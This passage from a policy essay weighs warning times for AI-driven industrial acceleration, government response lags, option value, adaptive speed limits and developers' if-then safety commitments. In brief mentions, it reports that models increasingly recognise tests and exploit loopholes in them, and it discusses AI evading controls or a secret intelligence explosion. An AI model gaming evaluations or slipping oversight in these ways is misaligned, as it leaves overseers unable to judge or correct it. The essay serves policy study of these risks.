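A later CRUX test is more relevant to fast AI progress. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes how the team gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions from two unpublished AI papers. The papers' human authors judged both results and rejected them. The agents proposed some impressive ideas but dropped their most ambitious goals within a day and finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

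The sample was only two papers, and the judges knew that an AI had written them. The team acknowledges that its leaders are known for doubting explosive AI progress, and it recruited collaborators who disagree with them. The result is good evidence that agents in mid-2026 had poor research judgement on these two questions, but it provides little evidence about work with clear right answers, where agents do much better.

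Neither test involved making a physical object. Kapoor and colleagues listed physical tasks among their plans, so CRUX may eventually include them. Anthropic has separately tested whether its models can control robots. When the models had to direct a robot's movements in detail, newer ones completed the full task in at most 5.5% of attempts, though they did better with ready-made movement skills. A sharp rise in that figure would be a useful early sign because it would appear before any factory could use the skill.

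### When usable warning falls below zero

If tests and forecasts can't settle the matter, people may have to rely on physical signs, and the delays then have to be shorter than the warning time. In the earlier example, people notice an automated sector when it reaches 1% of today's output, and it determines who holds power when it reaches 50%. The warning time ranged from 68 months, if the sector's output doubled every year, to 9 months, if its growth had been speeding up since it was the size of today's robot sales.

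For the reporting lag, we can use the nine months after the end of the year that the International Federation of Robotics takes to publish its yearly count. This estimate is low, since a robot installed in January is 20 months old when the count is published.

Three AI laws suggest roughly how long governments take to respond. California's SB 53, introduced in January 2025, took about 12 months to come into force. New York's RAISE Act, introduced in March 2025, took 22 months. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply 52 months later. The table shows how many months of usable warning would remain if governments responded at each speed.

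| Growth of the automated sector | Warning time | Left at California's speed | Left at New York's speed | Left at the EU's speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 68 | 47 | 37 | 7 |
| Growth rate doubles every 5 doublings, starting at 1% | 47 | 26 | 16 | −14 |
| Growth rate doubles every 3 doublings, starting at 1% | 38 | 17 | 7 | −23 |
| Growth rate doubles every 5 doublings, starting at 0.015% | 20 | −1 | −11 | −41 |
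| Growth rate doubles every 3 doublings, starting at 0.015% | 9 | −12 | −22 | −52 |

Steady growth leaves enough time at every speed. In the last two rows, all three responses come too late.

Faster statistics would help in one of these rows. With monthly machine-tool orders, which are published in about two weeks, California would have seven or eight months to spare in the 20-month case but would still be more than three months short in the 9-month case. If a legislature had already passed the measure and officials needed only one month to apply it, the 9-month case would also leave seven or eight months. That case requires both changes, because with yearly statistics the nine months would pass before anyone could act.

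These response times could be too short or too long. California's 12 months would almost double if we counted from the introduction of a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The three laws also mostly require companies to disclose and assess risks, and a law to stop them from building factories would meet far more resistance. But governments can move quickly with powers they already have. The United States announced broad export controls on advanced chips on 7 October 2022 and had them fully in force two weeks later.

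The calculation also assumes that people are still in control when the signs appear.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice between acting too early and waiting too long an "evidence dilemma". The dilemma arises because AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks takes time to collect and assess. It also influenced California's SB 53.

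Conclusive evidence isn't necessary for every decision. Suppose a measure costs C, and if fast compression is coming, it has a chance e of preventing a loss L. The measure is worth taking when the probability p of fast compression satisfies

p > C ÷ (e × L)

Suppose the loss is 100, again an invented number like the others here. Inspections that cost 0.1 and have a 10% chance of preventing the loss are worthwhile if p is above 1%. A long pause in AI development that costs 10 and has a 50% chance of preventing it is worthwhile only if p is above 20%. The analyst who went from 30% to 28% after a quiet year should still support both. If normal machine-tool orders had instead lowered the estimate to 8%, the analyst should support only the inspections.

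### Choices that people can't undo

The formula assumes that people decide only once. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why that can be a mistake when a choice is irreversible, as in the case of development that permanently destroys a natural environment. If people may learn more later, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016) notes that they accepted that the idea also applies outside environmental economics, and that a later economist equated quasi-option value with the expected value of information.

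Imagine that a government can permit fully automated factories now or decide in a year. The factories are worth 100 if they are safe, which is 95% likely, and cost 500 if they lead to disaster. Permission now is worth

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 500 = 70

If the government waits and learns for certain whether the factories are safe, it will permit only safe ones. That is worth 95, or about 90 if a year's delay costs 5% of the value. Waiting is clearly better. But if there is only a 10% chance of learning the truth during the year, and the government otherwise gives permission anyway, waiting is worth about 69, slightly less than going ahead. The break-even point is a 15% chance of learning. (If a disaster cost more than 1,900, permission without new information would be a mistake in either year.)

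The value of a delay therefore depends on what people learn during it. Physical evidence comes slowly, so a government that only waits for it could know no more at the end of the year. It would do better to use the time to produce evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks policymakers to set up reporting by AI developers for this purpose. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats gathering evidence as a complement to other policies, such as incentives for companies to insure themselves.

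Irreversibility can also be a reason not to regulate. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck extended the argument to investment in 1994. *Metis AI* (2026) summarises their conclusion that any irreversible commitment should have to meet a higher standard if its outcome is uncertain and its timing is flexible. A treaty that nobody can amend, or an agency that nobody can close, is also such a commitment. Measures that lapse unless lawmakers renew them are easier to justify.

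Economists have also found that the prospect of learning more doesn't always justify more caution today. *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) works out general conditions under which it does, and they depend on what the decision-maker values.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

People can learn about a technology by using it or by waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both. In the model, a company can expand a technology but never shrink it. Expanding reveals benefits and dangers but risks going too far, while waiting reveals some of them more safely but postpones the benefits. The company is too willing to take risks because it gains more than society does if things go well, or suffers less if they go badly.

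Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that when a regulator doesn't know what a company knows or wants, no policy they consider, including taxes, gives a better worst-case guarantee than an adaptive speed limit. This is a cap on how far the technology may expand in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. In their model, a company that expands more slowly than the cap doesn't hurt society, because it can still stop if bad news arrives. The regulator also has no reason to abandon the policy later, which isn't true of the alternatives.

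In an industrial explosion, such a cap could apply to the yearly growth of robot production or of computing power. The proof assumes that the regulator can see how far the technology has expanded and can enforce the cap. But secret programmes would hide some of the expansion, and the regulator could not enforce the cap on rival countries. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the cap should be, who should set it and how anyone would monitor it.

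### The case against acting early

If Amodei is right that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of medical progress within a decade, delay would also mean that many people die from diseases a faster programme would have cured in time. Early rules can make AI less safe by pushing work into secret projects or countries with weaker oversight. Both teams behind the joint essay think it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy, partly because people learn about its risks by using it, and defenders can use it too.

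The best example of a premature alarm may be the open letter of March 2023 that asked AI developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Koh and Sanguanmoo think it looks premature in hindsight, because stronger systems hadn't caused significant harm by mid-2026 and scaling them up had taught researchers a great deal. That describes what happened fairly, but a precaution can be sensible even if the danger doesn't materialise, and nobody in 2023 could have known the outcome.

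False alarms also make people stop listening to warnings. A government that had restricted robot makers in 2026 because of the boom in humanoids would have found it harder to get support for the next restriction, even with better evidence.

These are good arguments against a broad halt to AI development or robot manufacturing on present evidence. They are much weaker arguments against inspections, reporting duties or preparations that cost little and that a government can reverse.

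### Four ways to decide

| Policy | Main cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for physical evidence | Little at first, then a rushed response | Growth accelerates, or people lose control before factories appear |
| Act on AI research automation and capability tests | Restrictions that may turn out to be unnecessary | Developers hide their best models, or an AI behaves differently in tests |
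| Commit in advance to measures with set thresholds | Difficult negotiations now, and some false alarms later | Nobody measures the threshold, or those who made the promise withdraw it |
| Build resilience | Public money and somewhat slower adoption | AI becomes capable enough to get around the defences |

Waiting is a reasonable policy for someone who is confident that growth will be steady and that people won't lose control first. Steady yearly doubling would leave years to respond, and waiting avoids unnecessary restrictions. For anyone who lacks that confidence, the benefits of the other policies outweigh their drawbacks, and a government can combine them.

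### AI research automation and capability tests

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to automate AI research before it transforms industry. If they are right, signs of automated AI research would give earlier notice than any count of robots.

Outsiders may not see these signs, because developers can hide their best models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that some people find this especially worrying if products spread slowly, and that data on AI's automation of AI research remain limited. Both teams behind the joint essay agree that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and that governments should look out for one, though Narayanan and Kapoor doubt it will happen.

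Governments could ask developers how much of their research AI does without help, and how much this speeds up the work. The CRUX method offers an independent check. If agents began to produce papers that the original researchers accepted, across many questions, that would be a much clearer sign that AI can do research without help than another high score on a standard test. It would be a reason to worry about losing control even if no factories had been built, though it wouldn't be evidence of physical compression.

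Capability tests have already led companies to act before any harm was proven. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Hong and colleagues later found no clear benefit for beginners in a laboratory trial they ran that summer, though the trial was too small to rule one out. The safeguards may have been unnecessary for those models, but they didn't stop hundreds of millions of people from using AI for other things.

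Tests may also miss real dangers. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and that they exploit loopholes in the tests. A test result that shows a danger is therefore stronger evidence than one that shows none.

### Promises with a trigger

A threshold agreed in advance can remove most of the response time, which was the largest delay in the calculation above. AI companies call this an if-then commitment, a promise to take a certain measure if a model shows a certain capability. Bengio and colleagues compare the published safety frameworks of twelve companies. In their versions at the time, Meta said it would stop developing a model at the highest risk level, and OpenAI said it would halt development at the "Critical" level until its safeguards met a set standard.

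Six of the twelve frameworks, including those of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, cover AI that automates AI research or improves itself. None sets a threshold for automated factories or faster engineering, so physical compression alone would not cross any of their thresholds.

Governments could add physical thresholds. For example, they might agree that if orders for precision gears double within a year, and robot makers place most of the new orders, inspectors may examine how those firms and their AI suppliers work. A false alarm would waste some of the inspectors' time. A measure as expensive as a pause should require a higher threshold and several independent signs, such as shorter construction times along with a jump in AI research automation.

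Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary pledges unevenly. They add that outsiders have little information to check whether companies follow the newer frameworks, and that no standard external audit exists.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its rewritten policy, it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Close competition makes this kind of pledge more important but also harder to keep.

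OpenAI's promise has been tested. According to the company's *Path to Astra*, it paused some of its training for two weeks in August, and on 1 September it classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks. Two days later it began a limited release, with the full cyber capabilities reserved for a small group of testers. The company slowed down within weeks, faster than any of the three laws, but OpenAI itself decided when its safeguards were good enough to go on.

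### Measures that help in either case

Some preparations make sense whether compression turns out to be fast or slow. Bengio and colleagues' examples include stronger critical infrastructure, tools that detect AI-generated content, and institutions that can respond to new threats. The joint essay's two teams disagree about almost everything after 2030, but both support independent audits, better protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government. That expertise would also shorten the response time, because officials who already understand the data don't need months to work out what it means.

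Both teams also say that today's AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as data centres and nuclear weapons. Extending this rule to power stations and chip factories would keep AI dependent on human workers for longer, which would also prolong people's ability to reverse a mistake. Owners would give up more profit by following the rule as AI became better than people at running such plants.

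The teams disagree about how long such defences would last. Narayanan and Kapoor expect ways of controlling AI to keep working alongside efforts to give it the right goals. AI 2027 predicts that most of these controls will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so it treats resilience mainly as a way to gain time to solve alignment, which means training AI to act as people intend.
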